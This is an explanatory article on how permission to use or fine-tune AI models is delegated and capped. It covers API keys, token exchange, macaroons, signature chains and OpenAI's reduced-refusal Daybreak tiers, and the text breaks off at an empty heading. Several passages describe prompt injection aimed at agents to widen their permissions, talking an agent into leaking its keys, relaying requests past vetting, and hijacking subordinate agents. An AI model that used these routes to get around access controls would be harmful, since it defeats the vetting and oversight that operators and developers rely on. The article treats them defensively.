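# Delegating and capping permission to use or fine-tune AI models

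## What it means to pass on permission to use a model

Delegating permission to use an AI model means giving another party some or all of one's own access. Capping that permission means limiting its amount, such as the units of text per day, the money spent, or the number of training runs. Both are needed because of how companies sell access to their most capable models. The developer, the company that trained the model and first decides who may use it, seldom deals with everyone who ends up using it. It might sell access to a bank or a security firm, which becomes an operator and may want its contractors to use the model as well. Some operators are intermediaries, such as cloud platforms that offer several developers' models to their own customers. The end user is the person or program whose requests the model finally answers. The developer tends to know less about the end user with each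 handover.

### Weights, tokens and the API

A trained model is a set of files holding learned values, often billions of them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, calls these values parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly each input influences the output.

Inference means running a finished model on new input. The software splits the input text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or punctuation marks ("unbelievable" might become "un", "believe" and "able"). The model then repeatedly predicts a likely next token until the answer is complete. AI firms often charge by the token, as USCC notes, so capping tokens is a convenient way to limit the bill and, roughly, the computing work. Token counts don't measure danger, however, since a short piece of working attack code uses fewer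 tokens than a long, harmless report.

Most customers reach a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends text to a server, which runs the model and returns the answer. The weights stay on the server. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam compares this to renting a car without being allowed to look at the engine. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights. Anyone can then run or change the model, and the developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it.

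Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. ByteDance, for example, made a video-captioning model by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Fine-tuning produces a new saved version of the weights, called a checkpoint. Customers can also fine-tune a closed model if its developer offers the service. They upload examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the checkpoint on its own servers.

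### Lending the tool and keeping the file

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) discusses "central access licensing" as a possible security measure. Users reach certain capabilities at a central location, such as a group of secure, linked data centres, while the provider keeps the underlying code and sets terms of use. Companies were already doing this with commercial services such as image recognition and sentiment analysis (software that judges the tone of a text). Providers still use the controls the paper describes. Limiting the speed of use makes some large-scale abuse harder, and a written ban on malicious use gives the provider clear legal recourse.

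The report's appendix suggests central access as a topic for research, but raises doubts about it. A user who queries a model often enough may be able to reconstruct it from the answers. Providers might not be able to tell malicious uses from innocent ones. Central access also concentrates power in the provider, and some participants in the report's 2017 Oxford workshop thought that risks of this sort were the biggest threat from AI technologies. The appendix also suggests chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off them without first deleting the original.

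*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned the practice into a general theory of deployment. It starts from the idea that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share the model's file, and they can use the model to write essays or classify posts. A developer can let people use the model without giving them what they would need to rebuild it, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building.

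Structured access requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and how much, through measures such as vetting, rules about purposes, and quotas. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. Without this second set, use controls do little, because a user with the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer left out.

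Shevlane uses the case of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to show why sharing only some of a model's information is a poor way to control its use. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had full use of the model, while the rest could not use it at all, so the partial release could not allow good uses while blocking bad ones. The giver also cannot take shared information back, and the recipient can easily pass it on, and both problems bear directly on delegation. Shevlane accepts that developers could instead provide copies that run on the user's own machine with expiring licence keys, but judges these less secure than a cloud service because the developer cannot monitor their use.

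Shevlane considers the objection that controlling access to models centralises power in the hands of developers. The reply uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom (to do as one likes) and a power (over what others may do). Publishing a model gives each user a freedom but no say in how other people use it, so Shevlane argues that the way to share power is to place access decisions under wider governance, through regulation or independent bodies. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the developer in charge until somebody builds that governance. Delegation is a more ordinary way to move some of the power. A firm that may admit its own contractors holds a small power in Hohfeld's sense, because it decides whether they may use the model.

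### Five different rights

"Permission to use the model" can mean any of five things, and an operator may hold one without the next.

The simplest kind of permission is the right to send requests to a model and receive its answers. All traffic passes through a server that the developer or a cloud platform runs, and that server can count, filter or block it.

A developer can also grant the right to use a model with fewer refusals. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and they often add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These safeguards hinder some legitimate work, especially security testing. In Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity work, OpenAI therefore grants reduced refusals separately from access, so a customer can have access to a model and still be subject to the standard safeguards.

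The right to fine-tune lets the holder change how the model behaves. Fine-tuning can teach a model a company's house style, but it can also undo safety training, so a developer may want to see the training data or test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it.

The right to offer the model to others makes someone an intermediary. OpenAI prohibits reselling Daybreak access and proxying, which means passing other people's requests through one's own account. Companies that want to build on the restricted capabilities apply to a separate scheme, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. A partner there can embed approved capabilities in a bounded product, or run a managed service in which its own trained staff stay "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the outcome. According to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*, direct access to the model remains with the partners. A customer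 who receives a list of vulnerabilities benefits from the model but has no permission to pass on, which makes this about the simplest way for a developer to end a long chain of permissions.

The last permission is the right to hold the weights. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on a classified network on Venado, the laboratory's own supercomputer. Keating (2026) reported in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases. Van der Weij reproduces this passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

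Having one of these rights does not generally bring the others. A customer can fine-tune a model through an API without getting access to its weights, and permission to use a model with fewer refusals does not include permission to resell it. Holding the weights is the exception, because anyone with an unprotected copy can in practice run it without metering, retrain it, remove its refusals and serve it to others, whatever the contract allows. The only obstacles are special hardware and the threat of legal action.

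### Who delegates, and why

Permission most commonly passes from a developer to a business customer, and then to the customer's contractors. The developer wants the customer's money without having to vet every contractor. The customer wants its contractors to start work within days, using its account and staying within its budget, and it wants to be able to cut off a contractor's access the day the contract ends. A contractor may be unable to qualify for access alone.

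A cloud platform often stands between the developer and the paying customer. OpenAI, for example, makes Daybreak models available through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using various companies' models. The developer gains computing capacity and access to the platform's customers, the platform sells more computing, and the customer keeps a single bill and its existing security arrangements. A chain can also include a technology partner, a host laboratory and researchers from other laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, as a shared resource for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

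Outside testers need access because a developer's assurances about safety carry more weight when somebody else has checked them. Testers may need more access than a paying customer gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes graded levels of access for testers. The second level includes fine-tuning without filters, control over how the software picks each token, the probabilities behind those picks, and the responses of the safety classifiers.

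Permission is also limited in time. Frontier companies appear to have given testers no more than 20 business days, the minimum set by the EU's code of practice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, so each developer decides how far the permission extends.

In the business chains, delegation moves a decision to the party that knows the recipient. Unlike the developer, the security firm has met its contractors. But the developer knows more about how the model could be misused, and it takes much of the blame if the firm chooses badly. The developer therefore wants limits that still apply after it has granted the permission.

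### Signatures, bearer credentials and keys

Whoever runs the model needs a way to recognise a permission. A party shows that it has permission by presenting data called a credential, and many credentials rely on digital signatures.

A signer first generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Suppose the message *m* is "this firm may use this model until 31 March". The signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) and sends *m* and *s* together. Anyone with the public key can compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if *s* matches that exact message. If someone changes "March" to "May", the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. The check doesn't require contacting the signer, which makes signatures especially useful offline. But a valid signature doesn't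 show that the permission is still in force, or that whoever presents it is the intended recipient.

A bearer credential works for whoever has it, like a cinema ticket. An ordinary API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request, is a bearer credential. If a contractor pastes a firm's key into a public code repository, anyone who reads it can use the model on the firm's account until somebody cancels the key.

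A key-bound credential contains or points to the holder's public key. The server sends a fresh random number, the holder signs it with the matching private key, and the server checks the signature. A thief who has copied only the credential can't use it. FIDO2 hardware security keys apply the same principle to signing in, keeping the private key inside a small physical device. OpenAI requires individuals who apply for Daybreak to have one. Key binding protects well against theft but only weakly against a dishonest holder, who can lend out the device or secretly relay a friend's requests.

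### A firm, eight contractors and one isolated site

In a hypothetical case, a developer allows a security firm to use 10 million tokens a day of a restricted model for 90 days, or up to 900 million tokens in total. The firm has eight contractors and caps each at 2 million tokens a day. One contractor works at a site with no outside network.

The ceilings add up to 16 million, which is 6 million more than the firm has. This is sensible because contractors rarely all have a busy day at once, and an equal split would leave each with only 1.25 million. But five contractors at their ceilings can use up the day's allowance without breaking any rules. Checking each contractor against a personal ceiling therefore cannot protect the firm's total, so someone has to keep a joint count or set portions aside in advance.

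The isolated contractor cannot take part in a live count or send requests to the developer's servers, so a copy of the model has to run at the site, as o3 does on the classified network at Los Alamos. Permission that at first covered only sending requests now also involves somebody holding the weights.

Four questions apply to every mechanism that might serve this firm:

- Can the permission be narrowed? The firm may want one contractor to review code for a single client and do nothing else, and the contractor must not be able to widen that again.
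- Can the amount be limited? The limit has to hold for each contractor and for all eight together.
- Can a third party check it? A cloud platform, or the machine at the isolated site, may have to judge a credential that it did not issue.
- Can it be withdrawn? A contractor may leave on day 30, or the developer may have to cut off everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it suspended its Fable 5 model in June 2026. At the isolated site, a cancellation sent over the network never arrives.

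## How a credential can be narrowed and handed on

A security firm with one permission and eight contractors can share its key, ask the developer for eight new credentials, or write narrower credentials itself. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial AI platforms control access with keys, in the form of API tokens. Token exchange, in which the issuer swaps one credential for another, is a general web standard that model providers can adopt. Credentials that the holder can narrow without the issuer, such as macaroons and chains of signed certificates, come from research on cloud services and distributed systems. They appear to be only proposals for model access so far.

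### Sharing the key

The firm can simply send its API key to all eight contractors. This requires no work from the developer, and everyone can start the same day. But each contractor holds the firm's whole permission, and the developer's server treats them all as one customer. If a contractor leaves on day 30, the firm has to replace the key for the other seven too.

In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues compare handing over a credential to a nightclub member sharing a personal entry code with a friend. The member cannot shut the friend out without changing the code, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. The draft calls this impersonation and reserves "delegation" for cases where the giver can revoke the recipient's permission separately and trace its use to the recipient.

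A provider can meet both conditions by issuing a separate key for each contractor, but the same difficulty arises when a contractor needs to give someone else access, such as a specialist brought in for two days. In an example from the same draft, Alice lets Bob read a file by adding him to a list on her computer, and Bob then wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can change the list, so if she is away, Bob can either wait or give Carol his login details. Even if Alice does add Carol, the computer's log records that Alice made the change but not that Bob asked for it, so nobody can tell from the log who vouched for Carol.

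### Asking the issuer for a second credential

OAuth 2.0 is a common web standard that lets one service use an account at another without learning the password. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the service presents with its requests. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) extends OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the extension as RFC 8693.

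In the running example, the firm's software sends its own token to the developer's authorisation server and can add a second token that identifies the contractor. It requests a new token for a particular service and scope, perhaps code review with the restricted model. The server validates the tokens it receives, applies its own policy and returns a new token with a stated lifetime (one minute in one of the standard's examples). The contractor uses this new token and never receives the firm's token.

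The server can write the new token in two ways. An impersonation token names only the firm, so the model's server treats the contractor as if it were the firm. A delegation token names both and records that the contractor is acting for the firm. If the contractor's software makes a further exchange, the server can nest the earlier actor inside the record of the current one. The standard treats earlier actors as "informational only", so whoever receives the token must ignore them when deciding on access. The nested names help an auditor reconstruct the chain, but the server has to do any narrowing when it issues the token.

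Jones and colleagues leave the narrowing of a token's scope to the server's policy, so the standard does not require a new token's scope to stay within the old one's. Exchanging tokens also does not tightly link them. The old token normally stays valid, and revoking it does not necessarily revoke the new one. A developer that wants firm limits would have to enforce the scope limit and link the tokens itself. It should also make client software prove its identity before an exchange, since otherwise a thief with one stolen token can trade it for others.

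Products also differ in how they record delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for cases where AI agents and other software act for people across several organisations. A token in this format would separately identify the registered client software, the party that gave the authority and the party now using it. The format would not make the token narrower. The proposal is one person's draft from April 2026, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

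Token exchange requires the issuer to be online and take part in every handover. This is a burden, but it lets a developer learn of each contractor and turn any of them down. The developer loses that chance to refuse when a holder can narrow a credential without the issuer.

### Macaroons

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the right string for a message, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from the string.

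The developer picks a secret key *K* and an identifier *id* that will let it find *K* again. It then computes a chain of values, with one step for each condition *c*:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Each value is the key for the next step. The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the conditions in plain text and only the last value.

Suppose the developer gives the firm a macaroon with the conditions c₁ "restricted model only" and c₂ "until day 90", so the firm holds s₂. The firm wants one contractor to review code for one client until day 30, so it adds c₃ "code review for client A" and c₄ "until day 30". Its software computes s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃) and then s₄ = HMAC(s₃, c₄), and sends the contractor the identifier, the four conditions and s₄. When the contractor makes a request, the developer's server looks up *K*, recomputes the chain through all four conditions and compares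 the result with s₄. If they match, the server checks the request against each condition.

The contractor might try deleting "until day 30". A macaroon with only the first three conditions has to end in s₃, but the contractor has only s₄ and cannot recover s₃, the key used to compute it. Changing day 30 to day 60 also fails, because computing the new final value requires s₃. The contractor can add a fifth condition, "until day 90", but this does not extend access, because the server requires every condition to hold. OAuth tokens can use the same method, and Madden (2024) notes that the earliest expiry time in such a token applies.

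The chain restricts only the recipient. The firm still has s₂ and can hand out the broader macaroon whenever it likes.

A macaroon can also require proof from someone other than the developer. The firm might want proof that each contractor has recently signed in to the firm's login service. The firm's software picks a random key *r*, encrypts *r* and the statement to be checked ("this is contractor 5") for the login service, and encrypts *r* a second time under the macaroon's current final value. It adds both encrypted pieces to the macaroon as a condition. The contractor sends the first piece to the login service, which checks the sign-in and returns a second macaroon made with *r*, perhaps valid for only a few minutes. The developer's server can recompute every value in the chain, so it can decrypt the second piece to recover *r* and use it to check the second macaroon.

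The developer needs no relationship with the login service and never has to learn the contractor's name. Birgisson and colleagues consider this a privacy benefit. The developer of a restricted model might object, since only the firm would know who the users are.

Checking a macaroon requires the secret *K*, because the chain starts from it, but anyone with *K* can also create a macaroon with no conditions. The developer therefore cannot let a cloud platform or a computer at the isolated site check its macaroons without also letting it issue them. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this as a clear disadvantage and outline a variant that uses public keys. They also concede that macaroons' only real advantages over SPKI/SDSI, an older certificate system, are speed and ease of adoption. Madden adds that macaroons have no official standard and that many people dislike the software library that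 serves as one.

### Chains of signatures

A chain of signatures does away with the shared secret. The developer signs a certificate containing the firm's public key and the scope of the firm's permission. The firm then uses its private key to sign a certificate containing the contractor's public key and a smaller scope, and the contractor can do the same for somebody else. Every certificate has to obey one rule:

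scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent)

In words, the parent certificate must already permit everything that the child certificate permits. The running example might look like this:

| Condition | Developer to firm | Firm to contractor | Contractor to scanning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Restricted model | Restricted model | Restricted model |
| Purpose | Security testing | Code review for client A | Code review of one of client A's projects |
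| Valid | Days 1–90 | Days 1–30 | Day 12 |
| Further handovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To check the scanning program's credential, the checker starts with the developer's public key and uses it to verify the firm's certificate. That certificate contains the firm's public key, which the checker uses to verify the contractor's certificate. The contractor's public key is then used to verify the program's certificate. At each step, the checker compares the scopes and rejects the chain if one exceeds the scope before it, for example if the contractor has written "day 45" into the program's certificate. The last scope in an accepted chain therefore lies within the developer's original grant, no matter how many dishonest people handled the chain. Finally, the program signs a fresh number to show that it has the private key matching the public key in its certificate.

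None of these checks requires a secret, so a cloud platform or a computer at the isolated site can carry them out without gaining any power to issue permissions. However, the rule compares each certificate only with its parent, so limiting the eight contractors' combined use requires a separate count.

Some of the four conditions in the table are easier to enforce than others. The server can check which model it is running and the date. It can also count handovers, because each handover to a new key adds a signed certificate, and the number of further handovers allowed must fall by at least one each time. It can't count handovers of an ordinary macaroon, because the holder can pass on an exact copy that the server can't distinguish from the original.

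Limiting a credential to one purpose is much harder, because the text a server receives from a review of client A's code may look just like text from a review of somebody else's. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources, such as particular files, tools or databases, and recommend relying mainly on resource limits because software can list and check resources. The firm could do this by giving a contractor a tool that sends only client A's files to the model. If the contractor can type anything into the request, they can label it "client A" and ask about something else.

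Several systems use such chains. SPKI, the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, dates from the 1990s. Biscuit is a newer token format. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) groups it with macaroons as a token that holders can narrow but not widen. Bucci and colleagues list UCAN, or User Controlled Authorization Networks, among the technologies that might suit AI agents.

Certificate systems of this kind have existed for decades, yet Birgisson and colleagues found little use of them in the cloud. They suggest that the reason may be the amount of computation required, the need for coordination between organisations or the complexity of the software. Bucci and colleagues also warn that long chains take a lot of computation to verify, and recommend simple random tokens for servers that handle many thousands of requests a second. They recommend certificates where connections are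 unreliable, since a holder can delegate offline. Speed seems a weaker objection for AI models, which take hundreds of milliseconds or longer to answer. Getting developers, cloud platforms and customers to agree on one format is probably a bigger obstacle.

A chain of grants can also be valid but out of date. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) describes a verification function with five inputs: the credentials, proof that the presenter controls them, the ordered chain of grants, the verifier's policy, and recent information about what has been revoked. The last must come from outside the chain. The design is conceptual, and a developer using it for model access would still need to decide how recent the revocation information must be.

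Signed chains help with accountability. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, Alice can see that Dave's misuse came through Bob and take it up with him. Bob can then go to Carol, and Carol to Dave, so Alice needn't know Dave. A developer with a duty to screen users might not accept that, and could require proof of identity from everyone in the chain, much as Bucci and colleagues suggest requiring proof that a recipient has taken a training course. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical authorisation but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it.

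### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person asking it for something and uses that authority for them without checking whether they have it too. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, a compiler runs with Bob's permissions. Alice asks it to compile her code and write the output to Bob's log file. Alice can only read that file, but Bob can write to it, so the compiler overwrites the log and destroys the billing information in it.

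The firm could recreate this flaw with an internal gateway that holds the firm's broad credential and forwards the contractors' requests. Suppose the firm has a separate fine-tuned model for each client, and a contractor assigned to client A requests client B's model by name. The gateway has permission to use both models, so it forwards the request, and the developer's server accepts it.

The contractor should instead send a credential that covers the model it names, and the gateway should use that credential in place of its own. The request for client B's model then fails. This works best when each credential covers only one thing. If one credential covers ten models, the request must again name the model separately from the permission, which is how the confusion arose. Bucci and colleagues would have the contractor first derive a credential for only the model it wants, then send that.

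AI agents are unusually easy to confuse, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads (prompt injection). A narrow credential limits what the attacker can make the agent do, but does not prevent misuse within those limits. An agent with permission to email client A's test results can still send them to the wrong address, unless its credential also restricts who may receive them.

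### Stolen credentials and relayed requests

A stolen credential does less harm if it has been narrowed, and is harder to exploit if it is bound to the holder's key. OAuth offers two main ways to bind a token. With mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection prove they hold particular keys. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a small proof for each request.

A shared secret can serve the same purpose. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype in which a central service gives an AI agent a temporary session key, which it issues only once. When the agent signs in to a website, the site displays a random 32-digit number. The agent returns the HMAC of that number under its session key, and the website fetches the same key from the central service to check the answer. The agent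 never sends the key to the website, but the website has to contact the central service, which would again rule out an isolated site.

All of this assumes that the holder can keep a key secret. Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models can, because someone may be able to talk an agent into revealing it. They include Alan Karp's proposal for a non-AI program that keeps the secrets, uses them on the agent's behalf, and can block dangerous requests.

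No credential can stop a willing holder from relaying requests for someone else. Suppose a contractor's friend writes a question, and the contractor signs it, sends it and passes back the answer. The developer's server receives a valid credential, a fresh signature and a question, just as it would if the contractor had written the question. Any check of the credential must therefore give the same result, even one that involves a hardware security key.

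A limit of zero further handovers therefore prevents only recorded handovers. Bucci and colleagues argue that such bans make systems less secure, because someone who needs help and cannot delegate will share a password, which often gives access to more than the one permission covers, or relay the helper's requests. Either way, the log records the wrong person. They propose letting the giver state a preference against further delegation while the system records any that occurs. They also describe an experimental system that warned employees when a delegation broke company policy and let them justify going ahead.

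Their argument is persuasive for a firm whose contractors have honest reasons to bring in colleagues. It is less persuasive for a developer that restricts a model because some people should not have it at all, since those people would welcome an easy way to get permission. OpenAI's ban on proxying in its Daybreak programme cannot technically prevent relaying, but it makes relaying a breach of the terms. A developer could also allow onward delegation only to recipients that prove they have passed vetting, which would give honest contractors less reason to relay in secret.

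### Delegation to AI agents

An AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a task with limited supervision, may hand parts of its work to other agents. Each of those agents needs some permission, perhaps for only a few seconds, and often nobody is watching.

South and colleagues propose a framework that builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth for signing in. A user signs in with an OpenID provider, such as the one behind "sign in with Google" buttons, and registers an agent there. The framework uses three tokens. The first describes the user, and the second describes the agent, including its capabilities and limitations if the user wishes. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when that permission expires, and where to check whether the user has revoked it. A website that trusts the provider can verify all three tokens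 before it lets the agent act.

Users may not want to write formal permissions, so the framework lets them describe permissions in ordinary language. For example, a user might allow an agent to read and change files for a project but keep it out of financial folders. A language model would translate this into formal rules, which the user would check before they took effect. South and colleagues admit that the model could mistranslate, that users could overlook the mistake, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain broader permissions.

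South and colleagues' method for passing limits from one agent to another is weaker than a chain of signatures. In their example, a project management agent sends an accounting agent a request and a description of its permissions. The accounting agent replies with a structured version of those permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and the user or the first agent approves and logs it. This creates a useful record, but it relies on the accounting agent to interpret the limits correctly and on someone to notice if it doesn't, whereas a certificate checker can reject an overly broad scope by calculation. The framework has other drawbacks, such as repeated sign-ins at different services and an OpenID provider that can see where each agent goes. It is a proposal, and the paper reports no trial of it.

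Dantuluri and Sundi make the harsher assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Even then, a well-governed system must keep the agent within the authority somebody has explicitly given it. They consider four attacks: confusing an authorised agent, stealing and reusing a token, using prompt injection to gain wider permissions, and taking over a subordinate agent that has more authority than its task needs.

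They derive eight requirements from these. Each permission has to trace back to a person and can only narrow at each handover. Credentials have to be short-lived and useless to anyone but their holder, and keys have to change automatically. Revocation has to take effect promptly, and a tamper-evident log has to record every sensitive action. Ordinary software outside the model has to decide what the agent may do. They consider the last requirement crucial because an attacker who controls a model also controls any decision left to it.

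Dantuluri and Sundi then examined three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They ran the attacks on LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a live model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. In their default settings, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements, though none claims to be an authorisation system and developers can add controls. MCP met some requirements at least in part. For instance, it ties each token to one server, which prevents its reuse at another. But it has no way to narrow permission from one agent to the next. The two tables that rate MCP differ on key changes, revocation and logging, so those three ratings are doubtful.

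Practice may be worse than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey in which Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 OAuth-enabled servers, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw.

In their gap analysis, Dantuluri and Sundi judge that macaroons and Biscuit provide traceable, narrowing permissions but only partly bind a token to its holder. Mutual TLS and DPoP bind the token but meet none of the analysis's other criteria. Token exchange can record the chain of delegation but only partly ensures that permissions narrow. They found no standard profile that combines these mechanisms so that every handover between agents produces a narrower, short-lived token that only its recipient can use, with software outside the model enforcing its limits.

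To show that the pieces fit together, they wrote such a system in about 160 lines of Python. A central program, the broker, issues a new token at each handover and checks every action. The system stopped all four attacks, withstood eleven attempts to defeat its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked subordinate agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

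The results show that the design works and adds little overhead, but some of the numbers are less informative than they look. The 8,100 figure counts every action in the simulated environment, because the comparison system gave every agent access to everything. Random forgeries are a weak test of a system based on HMAC, which is more likely to fail through stolen keys or programming errors. In a further test, a stolen token worked when the thief could also present the victim's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code or tested it with a live model. The broker must also be reachable at every handover and action, so the contractor at the isolated site would need one running there.

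## Checking every request at a central server

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can check permission each time someone uses it. A credential such as an API key can then be a meaningless string, because the server looks up what its holder may do. A customer can narrow a contractor's permission by changing a setting.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme is a well-documented example. It grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave verified security workers fewer automated refusals. In May 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders* (Tarre, 2026) described three levels of access: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). By November, the programme had two tiers, Blue and Red, and covered about a dozen models.

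### Approval, enablement and the request

A company needs OpenAI's approval before anyone there can use reduced refusals. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the company fills in a form, the verification firm Persona checks that the business is genuine, and OpenAI decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Blue covers everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red is for advanced, authorised security testing, and a company with Red must make its staff sign in through a single company login system. Buying other services from OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

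Every Daybreak control starts switched off, even after approval. An owner of the company's API organisation has to turn Daybreak on for a particular project, a subdivision of the account with its own keys. The account's default project isn't eligible, and someone who owns only the project can't change the setting. For staff who sign in to ChatGPT or to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a workspace owner similarly turns Daybreak on for roles or groups. Project changes take up to about 15 minutes to apply, and workspace changes up to about 10.

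The customer then has to switch the access on for each request. In the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for programs, the customer's software sets a field named access_programs.cyber to "daybreak_blue", "daybreak_red" or "standard". The Codex app has a toggle that is off by default. This lets a contractor keep ordinary safeguards for ordinary work. For instance, if an agent has to read an unfamiliar web page, the contractor can leave Daybreak off so that the model applies its full set of refusals to any malicious instructions hidden there.

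The effect is similar to narrowing a credential. OpenAI sets the organisation's ceiling, the owner gives part of it to a project or group, and the request uses some or all of that part. An owner can't enable a tier or model that OpenAI hasn't approved. What each tier allows depends on the model, as OpenAI sets out:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
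| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Because of this exception, what a user can do on some models depends partly on the approval their organisation holds, not just on the approval it gives them. If a firm with Red approval gives a junior contractor only Blue, the contractor can still get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models. The contractor can't use the Cyber models, and GPT-6.2 keeps its standard safeguards, but the firm has narrowed the permission less than it might expect.

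### One request from key to log

Suppose one of the firm's contractors wants to use GPT-6 Cyber to check whether a flaw in the firm's login page is exploitable. The contractor's software sends the question with an API key, the model's name and the Daybreak setting. OpenAI's help pages list the conditions the request must meet, but not the order in which the servers test them.

The key identifies both an organisation and a project. A key from a different project won't work, even if the same firm owns it.

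The server also checks the network address each request came from. By default, GPT-6 Cyber requires an IP allowlist, a list of addresses that may send requests. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, the server rejects a request from any other address, even if its key is valid. A thief with the firm's key would also have to send requests through the firm's network. The list does not protect against someone already on that network, and a contractor working from home has to connect through it.

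An allowlist can hold up to 50 addresses or ranges. A project's own list replaces the organisation's list, so a project can accept an address that the organisation's list excludes. In a chain of certificates, by contrast, each grant must stay within the one before. Since organisation owners have the permissions needed to manage these lists, the more likely danger is a careless owner.

The server next checks the organisation, the project and the model. OpenAI must have approved the organisation for Red and separately for GPT-6 Cyber, and the owner must have enabled Red for the project. The request must specify both the right model and the matching setting, because neither Red nor a Cyber model comes automatically with the other.

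An API key identifies the project making a request but not the person, and eight contractors could share that project. The firm can add a "safety identifier", a label that is unique to each user, but the server has to rely on the firm to match each label to the right person. If the contractor instead signs in to Codex with an approved ChatGPT account, OpenAI can connect the request to that account.

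A request that passes all these tests must also pass checks on its content. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated safeguards that look for suspicious activity on models OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.6 Cyber is rated High and GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical. A system-level safeguard can block the request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model. If the request reaches the intended model, that model can still decline to help. Daybreak reduces some of this friction, but OpenAI warns that it does not eliminate either kind of refusal.

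OpenAI's technical reference shows that the response has its own identifier, a creation time and a field for the access programme. OpenAI also keeps a log for detecting abuse, where it may store prompts, responses and the output of its classifiers for up to 30 days unless the customer has arranged otherwise.

None of this shows that the firm owns the login page. The server can check the contractor's access to the model, but it has no record of who has agreed to let whom attack which system. OpenAI leaves checking that agreement to the customer. If an AI agent can take sensitive actions, OpenAI advises the customer to compare each proposed action with the approved scope before it runs, ask a person about unclear cases, and block everything if the review system fails. The firm would in effect run a second central check, and would need its own log to connect a response with a contractor and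 a written authorisation.

### Hardware keys for individuals

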